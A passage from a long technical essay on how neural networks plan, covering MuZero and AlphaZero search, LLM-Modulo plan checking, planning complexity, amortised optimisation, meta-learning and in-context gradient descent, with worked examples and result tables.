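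"Eventually" can take a long time, though. Under the rule above, a move with a prior of 1%, competing with a move whose average stays at 0.6, gets its first visit only after more than 2,000 simulations. MuZero uses 800, so it would miss the 1% move even if that move wins. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* points out a related weakness in training, which is that AlphaZero can fail to improve its network when the search doesn't visit every move at the root. The guarantee also assumes that the world model is correct, so for MuZero it applies to the game as the network has learned it.

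### Could a network run the search itself?

The bookkeeping in the table is simple, and a network could in principle do it in its activations. Steven Byrnes accepted this in his 2020 post *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, since a recurrent network can emulate any algorithm, but he objected that it would be slow. Neural networks run as large batches of parallel arithmetic. Byrnes thought that a network which had to learn tree search would use this arithmetic to imitate a serial computer, then use the imitation computer to run a search that programmers could have run in parallel directly. He guessed that these two layers of emulation together would make the search a million times slower.

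Byrnes saw tree search as one of thousands of ways to process information, and he expected that many of them would not fit a neural network reasonably well. He also anticipated an appeal to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", which holds that general methods that use lots of computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. Byrnes agreed with Sutton, but pointed out that this doesn't mean every general method can solve every problem given enough computation.

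The weak point is the assumption that the network must imitate a serial computer. The distance sweeps on the star graph don't require this, because one layer can in principle carry out one sweep. Byrnes didn't measure the slowdown or derive it in detail, so the figure of a million isn't strong evidence.

Gwern offered TreeQN as a counterexample. This network builds a tree internally and learns by gradient descent to plan over it, without anything like a millionfold slowdown. Byrnes looked at the code and noted that people had deliberately added the tree operations. He still narrowed his claim to say that any particular architecture has some computations it can perform only extremely inefficiently, which leaves open whether tree search is one of them for transformers. TreeQN shows that a tree can run efficiently inside a network when designers put it there, but not that a transformer trained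 on text would develop one.

Given Byrnes's 2023 disclaimer, the argument is best read as a clear statement of the position, and not as his current opinion.

The commenter who told Gwern that MuZero needs its tree search in Go also said that the MuZero paper never tests the network on chess or Go without search. The commenter added that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, was tested this way and was not very strong. The claim about the MuZero paper seems correct. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network alone performed well on Atari games. The supplement to the journal version, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020), lists the network alone among the settings tested in Ms. Pacman, but for Go it mentions only different numbers of simulations. It also reports that longer searches helped much more in Go than in Ms. Pacman throughout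 training.

Gwern's evidence came mainly from games where search matters least. That doesn't refute his prediction that a much larger network could do without search, but the MuZero paper doesn't support the prediction for chess or Go.

### Plans that look right and plans that pass a check

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, argues for explicit machinery on different grounds. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he, Valmeekam and colleagues claim that language models can suggest plausible plans but can neither check plans nor reliably produce correct ones.

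They first argue that a language model takes the same time to produce its next token however hard the question is, so they don't think it can be reasoning in any principled way. This is the fixed-depth limit again, and it applies only to a single forward pass. They dismiss chain of thought in a footnote because it changes the original prompt, but written steps give a model more computation even if they change the prompt.

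Their next point is stronger. Planning requires knowledge of the available actions, including what each one needs and changes, and it requires assembling those actions so that they don't interfere with one another. Language models are good at supplying the knowledge. The need for assembly is easy to overlook when nobody will carry out the plan, as with a general outline for a wedding.

Blocks World, a standard test in which a robot arm stacks blocks, shows how actions can interfere with each other. The arm can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose the goal is a tower with A at the bottom, B on A and C on B. A plan that starts by putting C on B achieves part of the goal, but the arm then can't lift B onto A because C is on top of it. Both steps are needed, but the arm has to put B on A first.

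Kambhampati and colleagues infer from their tests that language models mostly retrieve plans that resemble ones they have seen. When they disguised the names of the actions and objects, GPT-4's success rate in Blocks World fell from about a third to a few per cent or less, although the problems were otherwise the same. Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program. The tests covered models from 2024 and earlier, so the scores don't show how newer models perform. Renaming is still a good way to separate planning from recall of familiar wording.

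Kambhampati and colleagues dispute the common argument that a model could check its own drafts because checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. They say this comparison is about computation and doesn't apply to a system that retrieves its answers. In one of their experiments, GPT-4 tried to colour graphs so that no two connected nodes had the same colour, then criticised its own solutions. It did worse with self-criticism than without, partly because it sometimes failed to recognise a correct colouring it had found and moved on to a wrong one.

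They concede that a language model could in principle be trained to verify plans, if no guarantee is required. The "can't" in their title therefore refers only to the models they tested and the absence of a guarantee. They don't show that no network could learn to check a plan.

### A loop with an outside judge

The proposed solution, LLM-Modulo, uses a language model to propose a complete plan and other programs, called critics, to check it. A controller turns the critics' objections into a new prompt, and the process repeats until every critic that checks correctness accepts the plan. Other critics may judge style or preferences, and these can be language models.

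On the star graph, a model might propose A1, A2, B3. A critic with the edge list would reject this plan because no edge runs from A2 to B3, and could report that error to the model. If the model then proposed B1, B2, B3, the plan would pass. The critic's feedback can be a simple "try again", a list of every error, or even a suggested repair.

A planning system is sound if every plan it accepts is correct, and complete if it always finds a plan when one exists. LLM-Modulo gets its soundness from its critics. Its completeness depends on the language model, because the critics can't approve a correct plan that the model never proposes.

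With a standard plan-checking program as the critic, the system solved 82% of Blocks World problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in a logistics domain. It solved only about 10% of problems in the disguised version of Blocks World, because the model rarely came up with a plausible candidate. Every plan the system returned was correct according to the critic's model of the domain.

A modest number of rounds can't make up for poor proposed plans. If each plan is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one correct plan in *k* rounds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Fifteen rounds give a 79% chance when *p* is 10%, but only a 1.5% chance when *p* is 0.1%. Useful feedback can improve these odds by raising *p* from one round to the next.

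LLM-Modulo has no search tree. Kambhampati and colleagues chose guessing and checking over handing the problem to a conventional solver, partly to avoid the computation that the solver's search requires. Their argument supports explicit checking, which is only one part of what a tree search provides.

LLM-Modulo is also a loop that runs until a test is met, as in the view that planning is repeated computation. If the loss is the number of errors the critics find, the loop repeats until that loss is zero. The two views differ over what computes the loss and whether the loss can be trusted. In an inner optimisation loop, the same trained network would both produce the candidate and score it, so an error in what the network has learned about the world could affect both. In LLM-Modulo, a separate program computes the loss from explicit rules.

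Small errors in the checking matter most on hard problems. Suppose the checker accepts every correct plan but also accepts a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. If the loop runs until something passes, the accepted plan is correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If a checker wrongly accepts 5% of bad plans, an accepted plan has a 69% chance of being correct when one proposal in ten is correct, but only a 17% chance when one in a hundred is. With a sound checker, *f* is 0 and an accepted plan is always correct. Running the loop for longer doesn't fix an unsound checker, because it produces more bad plans that the checker could wrongly accept.

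However, even a sound checker depends on its rules, and a plan that satisfies incomplete rules can still fail in the world. Someone has to write the rules, or extract them from a language model and correct them. Getting complete rules is easy for chess or a graph given as a list of edges, but much harder for most of what people ask language models to plan.

### How hard planning is in the worst case

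Planning researchers have a precise result about the difficulty of classical planning, in which one agent knows the starting state, every action has a predictable outcome, and the task is to reach a goal. The problem represents the world as *n* facts, each true or false, and lists what each action requires and changes.

A short description can cover many states, since *n* facts allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million billion for 50 facts. The distance sweeps on the star graph stored a number for every node, which is infeasible at this size. A tree search avoids this by generating only the states it visits, but so does a planner that revises a single plan.

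In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. "Complete" means that planning is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, so a fast method for all planning problems would give a fast method for all the others. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

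Some of the difficulty comes from the length of plans. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs has a short description, but its shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. If plans are limited to polynomial length, the problem falls into NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. LLM-Modulo needs this limit too, because a critic can't quickly check an extremely long plan.

The theorem is no reason to prefer trees, because it applies to every method, and tree search also takes exponential time on the worst problems. It does rule out a fixed-depth transformer that solves every classical planning problem, at every input size, in one forward pass. Unlike the limit for graphs, this one doesn't rest on an unproven conjecture, because one pass with realistic numerical precision can solve only problems that need logarithmic memory, and polynomial memory provably solves more. A polynomial-length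 chain of thought raises the limit to polynomial time, which is probably still not enough to solve every planning problem.

The theorem implies very little about typical problems. The Tower of Hanoi has a long solution, but a simple rule gives each next move. Blocks World is easier still if the plan doesn't have to be the shortest. Putting all *n* blocks on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up never takes more than 2*n* moves. The worst-case complexity of planning therefore doesn't explain why a language model fails at Blocks World.

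## The view that networks learn the results of planning, and where meta-learning comes in

Somebody once had to work out the table-first rule for Blocks World, but anyone can now apply it without searching. People who hold the third account of planning think trained networks mostly work this way. In their view, training uses a lot of computation to find out which actions turn out well, and the finished network applies the result.

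### Solving each problem afresh or learning the answers

This account rests on the distinction between direct and amortised optimisation. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, writes the problem as

y*(x) = the y that minimises f(y; x)

Here x is the context, such as the current angles of a robot's joints, y is the answer, such as the forces its motors should apply, and f is the objective. A direct optimiser searches for the best answer, y*(x), from scratch for each x. An amortised optimiser is a learned function ŷ(x), usually a neural network, that approximates y*(x). It is called amortised because the computation done in one long training run is spread over many quick answers. In one of Amos's examples, a model of handwritten digits, the trained network handled a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

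Amortising the two-push planner saves computation, but the learned rule doesn't adapt when the cost function changes. With the goal at position 1, gradient descent needed a few updates to find that each push should be about 0.476. For a goal at any position g, the best push is g/2.1, or about 0.476g. A network that had learned this rule could compute the push with one multiplication, without a loop or a world model. Suppose the weight on effort in the cost function then rises from 0.1 to 1. For a goal of 1, the best push drops to a third. The gradient planner finds the new answer because it works from the cost function, but the network keeps giving 0.476 until someone retrains it.

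Amos calls such a network fully amortised, because it never uses the objective after training. A semi-amortised model still uses it, usually over several iterations. It might start from the learned guess of 0.476 and take a few gradient steps on the new cost. AlphaZero is a similar hybrid, since its search uses the network's learned priors and values to choose moves. According to Amos, full amortisation works best when solutions vary predictably with the context and the range of contexts isn't too large.

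The learned function need not store plans that a planner once computed. Training can use known solutions, as when a chess network learns to imitate a search program's moves. It can also minimise the objective itself, averaged over many contexts, which requires no known solutions. Reinforcement learning often works this way. Reward makes good actions more probable, and the finished policy can behave as if someone had planned its actions, even if nobody did.

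Developers use both amortised and direct optimisation with language models. If they have a network that scores answers, they can train the model until it tends to give high-scoring answers at the first attempt, which is amortised optimisation. For direct optimisation, they can leave the model unchanged, generate a hundred answers to each question and keep the one that scores highest.

### Whether amortised training produces an amortised network

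Beren Millidge, who applied the distinction to AI safety in work for the company Conjecture, argues that nearly all current machine learning is amortised. He expects the two kinds of system to improve in different ways. A chess program that searches needs only the rules, and it keeps getting stronger with more computing time. An amortised player has to train on millions of games, and in unfamiliar positions it plays only as well as it can generalise. More training brings it closer to the distribution of solutions in its data, which may not include the best solution.

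Millidge also doubts that current networks can easily contain a powerful direct optimiser, because a forward pass has a fixed length, no recurrence and no support for branching. He accepts that training might produce one anyway, if solving the problem directly is the best way to get the right answer. One might also form across several forward passes, connected by the tokens the model writes.

One reader objected that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs. The assumption that it needs recurrence comes from graph search, and feed-forward networks can compute a very wide range of functions. This is right in principle, because *K* rounds of a loop can be unrolled into *K* layers. The same reader thought language models imitate goal-directed people well enough to suggest something close to search in the forward pass. That inference is much weaker because, as another reader replied,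 training on such a scale could also produce rules of thumb that look goal-directed but involve no search.

The word "amortised" describes how a network was trained, which leaves open how it works inside. Language models learn to match the distribution of human text, some of which was written by people who planned. A model could predict a planner's next step by doing the planning itself, but a shortcut that gives the same prediction would do equally well in training.

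### From reflex to deliberation

Gwern takes a middle position in a comment on *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* (johnswentworth, 2024). The post starts from a common picture of a Bayesian agent, which lists every course the world could take, assigns each a probability, and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. Gwern thinks real agents, including language models, rarely do anything like this, because making the best possible decision would require working backwards through the whole tree of future choices. An agent can do anything from reacting by hardwired reflex to thinking for hours about a tree of possibilities, depending on the time and computing power available.

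He prefers "amortised" to "cached" because "cached" suggests looking up a stored fact, whereas the network has learned something closer to a skill. He also borrows a comparison with software, in which an interpreter runs a program flexibly but slowly, and a compiler turns the same program into fast code that does only one job. In his account, training gradually compiles the full calculation into fast rules, which may be as simple as keeping one running total and changing course when it crosses a threshold.

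Almost any behaviour fits somewhere on a spectrum this wide, so the view is not very informative until someone works out where a particular network falls on it. Researchers have done this for networks trained by meta-learning on tasks simple enough that the best strategy is known.

### How training over many tasks produces a learner

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that an agent trained in a single maze learns only the solution to that maze. If each episode uses a new maze from a large family, no fixed route works, so training favours a network that explores and then uses what it finds. The weights no longer change after training, so the network has to store whatever it learns about the current maze in its activations.

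Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) tested this with recurrent networks in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. They drew a new task for each episode and reset the network's activations at the start. At every step, the network received its previous action and the resulting reward as input. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to increase the total reward. When they froze the weights after training, the network still improved within each new episode. Without the reward in its input, it did no better than chance on the bandit problems described below.

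Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) reported nearly the same method in *RL²* at about the same time. Their network kept its activations across several episodes of the same task, and training maximised the total reward over all of them. This rewarded exploration, since a poor first episode could lead to better ones later. A recent survey, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes changes to the weights as slow learning and changes in the activations as fast adaptation.

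Many of the tests were bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. One of Wang and colleagues' versions had eleven arms and allowed five pulls. Nine arms paid 1, a target arm paid 5, and the last arm paid at most 1, but its payout revealed which arm was the target. The network learned to pull the informative arm first, then the target four times. This earns 20.55 on average, while trying the other arms one by one until the target turns up would earn about 11.

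The agent gave up immediate reward for information it could use later. It could have done this without planning, because the informative arm was the same in every episode. A network that has learned the fixed rule "pull arm 11, then pull the arm it points to" doesn't need to work out any consequences. The result therefore fits the third account at least as well as it fits planning.

### Counting heads and tails

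Ortega and colleagues give an example in which the compiled rule is visible. A coin has an unknown bias, and at first every bias is equally probable. A full Bayesian calculation gives each possible bias a weight, updates all the weights after each toss and averages the predictions. For this problem, the calculation reduces to

P(next toss is heads) = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

After two heads and one tail, the probability that the next flip is heads is 3/5. The counts of heads and tails are a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything relevant to the prediction. A head followed by a tail should therefore leave a predictor in the same state as a tail followed by a head.

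Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells to predict such tosses. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid very similar to the grid of counts. The network behaved like a Bayesian predictor without explicitly weighing the possible biases.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the best possible strategies. Mikulik and colleagues also trained a network to translate the internal states of the optimal algorithm into those of the meta-trained network, and another to do the reverse. In the tasks the paper illustrates, the translated states produced similar outputs.

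They found that the match between translated states was often no worse before training than after it, perhaps because even a random recurrent network retains traces of its inputs. This supports the warning that probes can detect information a network never uses.

The bandit tasks illustrate compiled planning. The best strategy weighs the immediate reward from an arm against the value of learning more about it for later pulls. Mikulik and colleagues computed this strategy from Gittins indices, which are scores for each arm that can be worked out in advance. The network matched the strategy's rewards using a running summary of past results. It did not need to look ahead at run time because training had already taken later pulls into account.

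Training doesn't always find the best strategy. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a meta-trained network approximates that strategy if it is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum. On bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, Duan and colleagues' network earned 438.9 on average, against 463.7 for the Gittins strategy. The same network matched Gittins when they trained it to imitate that strategy's choices, so it could represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning hadn't found it.

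### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Language models may get similar training without anyone arranging it. Ortega and colleagues show how meta-learning can arise when a predictor with limited memory reads one long stream of data. Whenever its memory returns to the same state, the stretch that follows acts like a new task. Language models learn from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning.

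In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and co-workers proposed a mechanism. Suppose the input contains *n* examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and a model predicts y as wx. Its loss, halved and averaged over the examples, is

L(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One gradient step with step size η changes the weight to

new w = w − (η/n) Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

If w starts at 0, the new weight is (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, and the prediction for a new input q is

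(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ × q)

An attention layer can compute this sum because it adds up information from the examples in proportion to their scores. Linear attention uses the raw scores, without turning them into weights that add up to one. If the score is xᵢ × q and the information is (η/n) yᵢ, the output is exactly the prediction of a model that has taken one gradient step, and the weight w does not have to appear in the network.

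With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow y = 2x, and a step size of 0.2, the layer's output for a new input of 3 is 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3. A weight of 1 would give the same prediction.

To take another step, the layer also subtracts the current prediction for each example from its y, which reduces the values 2 and 4 to errors of 1 and 2. The next layer does the same sum with these errors and adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 × 3) = 1.5 to the prediction.

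| Layers applied | Equivalent weight | Loss | Prediction for input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.313 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.078 | 5.25 |

The errors halve at every layer, and the prediction approaches the correct answer, 6. A feed-forward network can therefore run an optimisation loop, as the reader who disagreed with Millidge suggested. Von Oswald and co-workers also trained linear attention layers on regression problems, and a single trained layer closely matched the construction.

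The loop still depends on what training has stored, including the step size. With the examples (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule, a step size of 0.2 makes the weight alternate between 0 and 4 forever. Training has to fit the step size to the inputs the network is likely to receive.

The construction suits a looped transformer because every layer performs the same operation. In 2024 Khashayar Gatmiry and co-workers proved that, for looped linear transformers trained on random linear regression, the best weights implement several steps of gradient descent, each scaled to suit the training data. They also proved that an idealised version of training finds such weights. This is a rare case where theory covers both what a network could represent and what it learns.

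### Doubts about real language models

Gwern cites this line of work as evidence that transformers do a little explicit optimisation at run time, on top of abstractions that training has already computed. Another reader doubted that this happens outside toy models. The original experiments used shallow networks with simplified attention on linear regression, a much simpler setup than a commercial language model.

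The worked example would come out differently in a language model, because its positions can't use information from later ones. The first example couldn't use the second, so after one layer the first example's remaining error would be 1.8 instead of 1. The second layer would then predict 4.74 for an input of 3, instead of 4.5. The network would no longer be doing gradient descent on both examples, even though 4.74 happens to be closer to 6. In 2023 Nan Ding and co-workers showed that, with this restriction, such a network isn't guaranteed to reach the best fit even with unlimited examples.

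Even in regression, transformers may not be using gradient descent. Deqing Fu and colleagues reported in 2023 that transformers improve from layer to layer more like Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss and needs far fewer steps. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on natural text, with actual gradient descent on the same examples, and found that the two changed the model's output probabilities differently.

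The examples may also mainly identify a task that the model already knows. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, and accuracy on many classification tasks barely fell. It should have fallen sharply if the model were running a loop that fitted the labels. If in-context learning mostly selects among tasks covered in training, extra steps can only find the nearest familiar task, which may be the wrong one.

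Work from 2025 hasn't settled the matter. Benoit Dherin and co-workers proved that context has the same effect on a simplified transformer block as a small change to its feed-forward weights. But this holds whether or not the context is useful, so it doesn't show that the change reduces an error. Von Oswald and another group designed a layer that explicitly solves a regression problem at every token, so that training doesn't have to discover the procedure. The case for inner gradient descent is therefore strong in small transformers trained on regression but weak in large language models trained on text.

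### A learning loop and a planning loop

Even a real loop of this kind would be a learning loop. It improves a predictor against data that the network has already observed, whereas planning improves actions against outcomes that the network predicts. Suppose that in the example above x is an action, y is its result, and the agent wants a result of 6. The two loops would then make different changes:

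- Learning changes w to reduce (w × observed x − observed y)².
- Planning changes x to reduce (w × x − 6)².

After three learning steps w is 1.75, so a planner would choose an x of about 3.43. The true rule is y = 2x, so the real result would be 6.86, which the learning loop could use to correct w. A network with only the learning loop could predict the result of any given x, but would have no procedure for choosing x.

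Wang and colleagues looked for signs of planning with the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to distinguish planning from habit. One action leads to state A 75% of the time and to state B otherwise, and the other action has these probabilities reversed. In each episode, one state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose the agent takes the action that usually leads to B, happens to reach A and gets a reward. An agent acting from habit would repeat that action, but the trained network switched to the action that usually leads to A, as an agent that takes the probabilities into account would.

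*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) lists this among the successes of meta-reinforcement learning, describing it as the emergence of "model-based" behaviour. Wang and colleagues, however, suspected that their network wasn't looking ahead. The odds of reaching each state never changed between episodes, so a learned rule such as "after a reward in A, take the action that usually leads there" would be enough to produce the behaviour.

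Duan and colleagues' tests avoid that problem because the researchers drew new transition probabilities for every task. Each task had ten states and five actions, and each episode lasted ten steps. They compared their network with methods that estimate a model of the task and compute a policy from it. The table gives the average total reward.

| Episodes per task | Random actions | Best model-based method | Meta-trained network |
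|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| 25 | 250.2 | 427.8 | 445.7 |
| 50 | 499.7 | 930.7 | 936.1 |
| 75 | 749.9 | 1449.2 | 1428.8 |
| 100 | 999.4 | 1973.9 | 1913.7 |

The network can't have memorised the transitions, yet it did better than the explicit planners when there was little experience to learn from. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the network switching earlier from exploring to exploiting what it knew. The test is also a weak test of planning, because any action could lead to any of the ten states, so the immediate reward probably mattered more than later consequences. Duan and colleagues didn't look inside the network for predicted states.

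Mazes are a better test, since a wrong turn can matter many steps later. Wang and colleagues cite 2007 work by Roman Ilin and others, in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes learned to approximate dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes the distance sweeps on the star graph. This suggests that networks are more likely to learn a real planning procedure when training varies the structure of the world, not just the location of the reward. But the network's design also helped, because it had one small unit for each square of the maze.

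More recent systems often combine meta-learning with hand-built planning. In 2023 Kristopher Jensen and co-workers let a meta-trained recurrent agent imagine a sequence of its own actions before it moved. The agent learned when to do this, and the imagined sequences improved its choices. In 2025 Jaehyeon Son and co-workers trained transformers to learn a world model in context, predicting the results of actions in an unfamiliar task from the history in their input. A search procedure written in ordinary code outside the network then used these predictions to choose actions.

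Other work from 2025, by Jiuqi Wang and co-workers, comes closer to an inner loop. They showed that a transformer can learn to estimate state values in its forward pass from observed transitions and rewards. With accurate values, an agent can choose good actions by looking one step ahead, but this transformer only evaluated a fixed policy and didn't improve the actions.

Ching Fang and Kanaka Rajan examined a transformer that had learned to navigate unfamiliar environments in context. As it took in experience, it stored intermediate results in the activations at earlier positions, then retrieved them when it had to act. This strategy matched neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. It lies between reflex and deliberation on Gwern's spectrum, because the network computed something new about each environment but did some of that computation before it had to decide.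 A researcher who looked for planning only when the network chose an action could miss the earlier computation.

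## Whether tree search is itself an optimisation loop, and when it can be dropped

AlphaZero combines all three accounts of planning. A program searches a tree, the network that guides it has learned from earlier searches, and the search is itself a form of optimisation. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) proved the last point by showing that the visit counts at a position approximate the solution of a specific optimisation problem.

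### The objective behind the visit counts

When a search ends, each move has received some share of the visits, and AlphaZero uses these shares as an improved policy. Let y(a) be the share of move a, P(a) its prior and Q(a) its average value. Grill and colleagues' objective is to maximise

Σₐ Q(a) y(a) − λ Σₐ P(a) log(P(a) / y(a))

The first sum is the expected value of choosing moves in the proportions y. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when y equals the prior and grows as y moves away from it. It becomes infinite if y gives no weight to a move that has some weight in the prior, so the best policy gives every such move some weight.

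The weight λ sets the price of leaving the prior:

λ = c√N / (N + number of moves)

Here *c* and *N* are the constant and the total visit count in the search's selection rule. Once simulations outnumber moves, λ falls roughly as 1/√N, so the network's first guess matters less as the search runs more simulations.

The policy that maximises the objective is

y(a) = λP(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is a constant, larger than every Q, that makes the shares add up to one. Suppose there are two moves with priors of 0.5 and values of 1 and 0. With λ at 0.5, α is about 1.309, and the shares are 0.25/0.309 ≈ 0.81 and 0.25/1.309 ≈ 0.19. With λ at 0.1, α is about 1.052 and the shares are about 0.95 and 0.05. If *c* is 2, λ reaches these two levels after roughly 12 and 400 simulations.

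To see why the visits approach these ideal shares, write the selection score in terms of λ. Grill and colleagues count one extra visit for every move, which avoids dividing by zero, and the score becomes

score = Q(a) + λP(a) / (current share of a)

Rearranging the solution gives Q(a) + λP(a)/y(a) = α for every move, so all the scores are equal at the ideal shares, as Frankston and Howard (2026) point out in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*. A move scores above α if it has less than its ideal share of visits, and below α if it has more. The search follows the highest score, so it gives the next visit to a move that is short of visits. Grill and colleagues also prove that increasing this move's visit count raises the objective fastest. Each simulation is therefore as close to a gradient step as the search can get, given that it can only add whole visits.

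The table shows the two moves from the example, with *c* set to 2 and the values fixed at 1 and 0. The shares include the extra visits.

| Simulations done | Visits to better and worse move | Better move's share | Its ideal share | Next visit goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.76 | Worse move |
| 4 | 3 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.77 | Better move |
| 8 | 7 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | Worse move |
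| 9 | 7 and 2 | 0.73 | 0.80 | Better move |
| 12 | 10 and 2 | 0.79 | 0.81 | Better move |

The ideal share rises during the search because λ falls, and the visits follow it. If the ideal shares were fixed, the error would be at most (number of moves − 1) / (number of moves + N), or about 0.07 after 12 simulations here. In a real search the values change too, so this bound is only a guide.

### The values still come from the tree

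At a single position, AlphaZero's search is therefore an iterative optimiser, because it has a candidate policy that each simulation corrects towards the optimum of an objective. However, the program never computes this objective, and its designers wrote the selection rule by hand, independently of the research on policy optimisation. A strict reader of Hubinger and colleagues' definition could object to calling the search an optimiser, as with the distance sweeps.

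Visit counting can also be dropped. Grill and colleagues built a version of MuZero that computes the ideal shares directly and uses them to search, act and train the network. In Ms. Pacman, with only 5 simulations per move, it learned faster and scored much higher than ordinary MuZero. From about 24 simulations upwards, the two reached similar scores. With few simulations, visit counts approximate the ideal shares only crudely, and a newly discovered good move needs many visits before its share reflects its value, whereas the exact solution adjusts immediately.

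However, the proof takes the Q values as given, while the search gets them by expanding branches. Frankston and Howard use a small one-player game to show why this matters. Going left ends the game with a reward of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, where left gives −3 and right gives 2, so the best plan is to go right twice.

Suppose the network's prior gives the moves equal probability. If the search values the first right turn by following that prior, it gets the average of −3 and 2, which is −0.5. With about 1,000 simulations and *c* at 1, an exact solution to the objective at the start then puts about 99% of the weight on going left, which is the wrong move.

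If the search works back from the ends of the branches, it solves the objective at the second choice first, and the policy there puts 99.6% of its weight on the reward of 2. This raises the value of the first right turn to about 1.98, so the policy at the start goes right 98.4% of the time.

Frankston and Howard turn this into a complete algorithm. It distributes simulations over the tree in proportion to the network's priors, then computes the ideal policies from the ends of the branches back to the root. Since it doesn't need the result of one simulation to choose the next, it can evaluate whole levels of the tree together. In Othello, a search with 1,024 simulations took 8.9 milliseconds, compared with 390 for the standard method. The drawback is that the search can't shift simulations towards a branch that starts to look good, but networks trained this way still reached the same quality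 in about a third of the time.

So a formula can replace the adaptive loop of visits, but this algorithm still uses a tree. Finding a steadily improving policy inside a network would therefore not rule out tree search, because tree search produces one too. Researchers would also have to use the activations to work out where the values come from.

### AlphaGo Zero without its search

A network could avoid expanding branches if it had already learned accurate values or good moves. AlphaGo Zero's training is meant to produce such a network. The program plays against itself and runs a search in each position. It then adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the share of visits each move received in the search, and its value estimate towards the game's result. The improved network guides the next round of searches. Training a network to reproduce the output of a slower procedure, such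 as this search, is called distillation.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, tested how much of the search's playing strength the network had learned. After 40 days of training and 29 million games, they had the network play alone, choosing its most probable move. They compared its Elo rating with that of the full program, which had 5 seconds per move. A 200-point Elo lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning.

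| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone nearly matched AlphaGo Fan, which used search and ran on 176 graphics processors, so the LessWrong commenter who called the network not very strong was too harsh. But adding search raised its rating by 2,130 points. A gap that large implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though this is an extrapolation because the ratings are so far apart.

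More training of this kind needn't close the gap, because a better network also improves the search it guides. The test may understate what the network had learned, because it used the move probabilities but not the value estimates. In later chess tests, choosing moves with a value network alone worked better than choosing them by move probabilities alone.

### MuZero needs search mostly in training

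In a system like MuZero, search supplies the move probabilities that the network learns to imitate, chooses the actions that generate training data, and chooses actions in the finished system. Hamrick and colleagues separated these three uses by switching search on and off for each of them on eight tasks. They scaled the scores so that 0 is an untrained network and 100 is full MuZero.

| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
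|---|---|
| Nowhere; the model looked only one step ahead | 46.7 |
| To set training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and to choose actions in the test | 100 |

Across tasks, an agent that learned with search and then played without it kept a median of about nine tenths of the score. Search at test time made little difference in most tasks but was crucial in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum.

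Hamrick and colleagues got surprisingly good results when they limited the search to two steps during training. The trained network still performed reasonably well in Sokoban and Go when they tested it without any search. This is probably because each short search ends in a learned value, which already includes later rewards. Training then updates the values to include two more steps, and the next short search builds on them, much as the distance sweeps spread information one node at a time.

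Extra search can also make a trained agent worse. With 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, the median score fell 4.7 points below the normal setting, possibly because errors in the learned model build up. Breadth-first search hurt performance far more because it tries every action, including ones the trained policy would almost never choose, and the learned values for those actions were unreliable. Performance collapsed even when an exact simulator replaced the learned model, because the search still relied on the learned values at the ends of its branches.

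### Chess at grandmaster level without a search program

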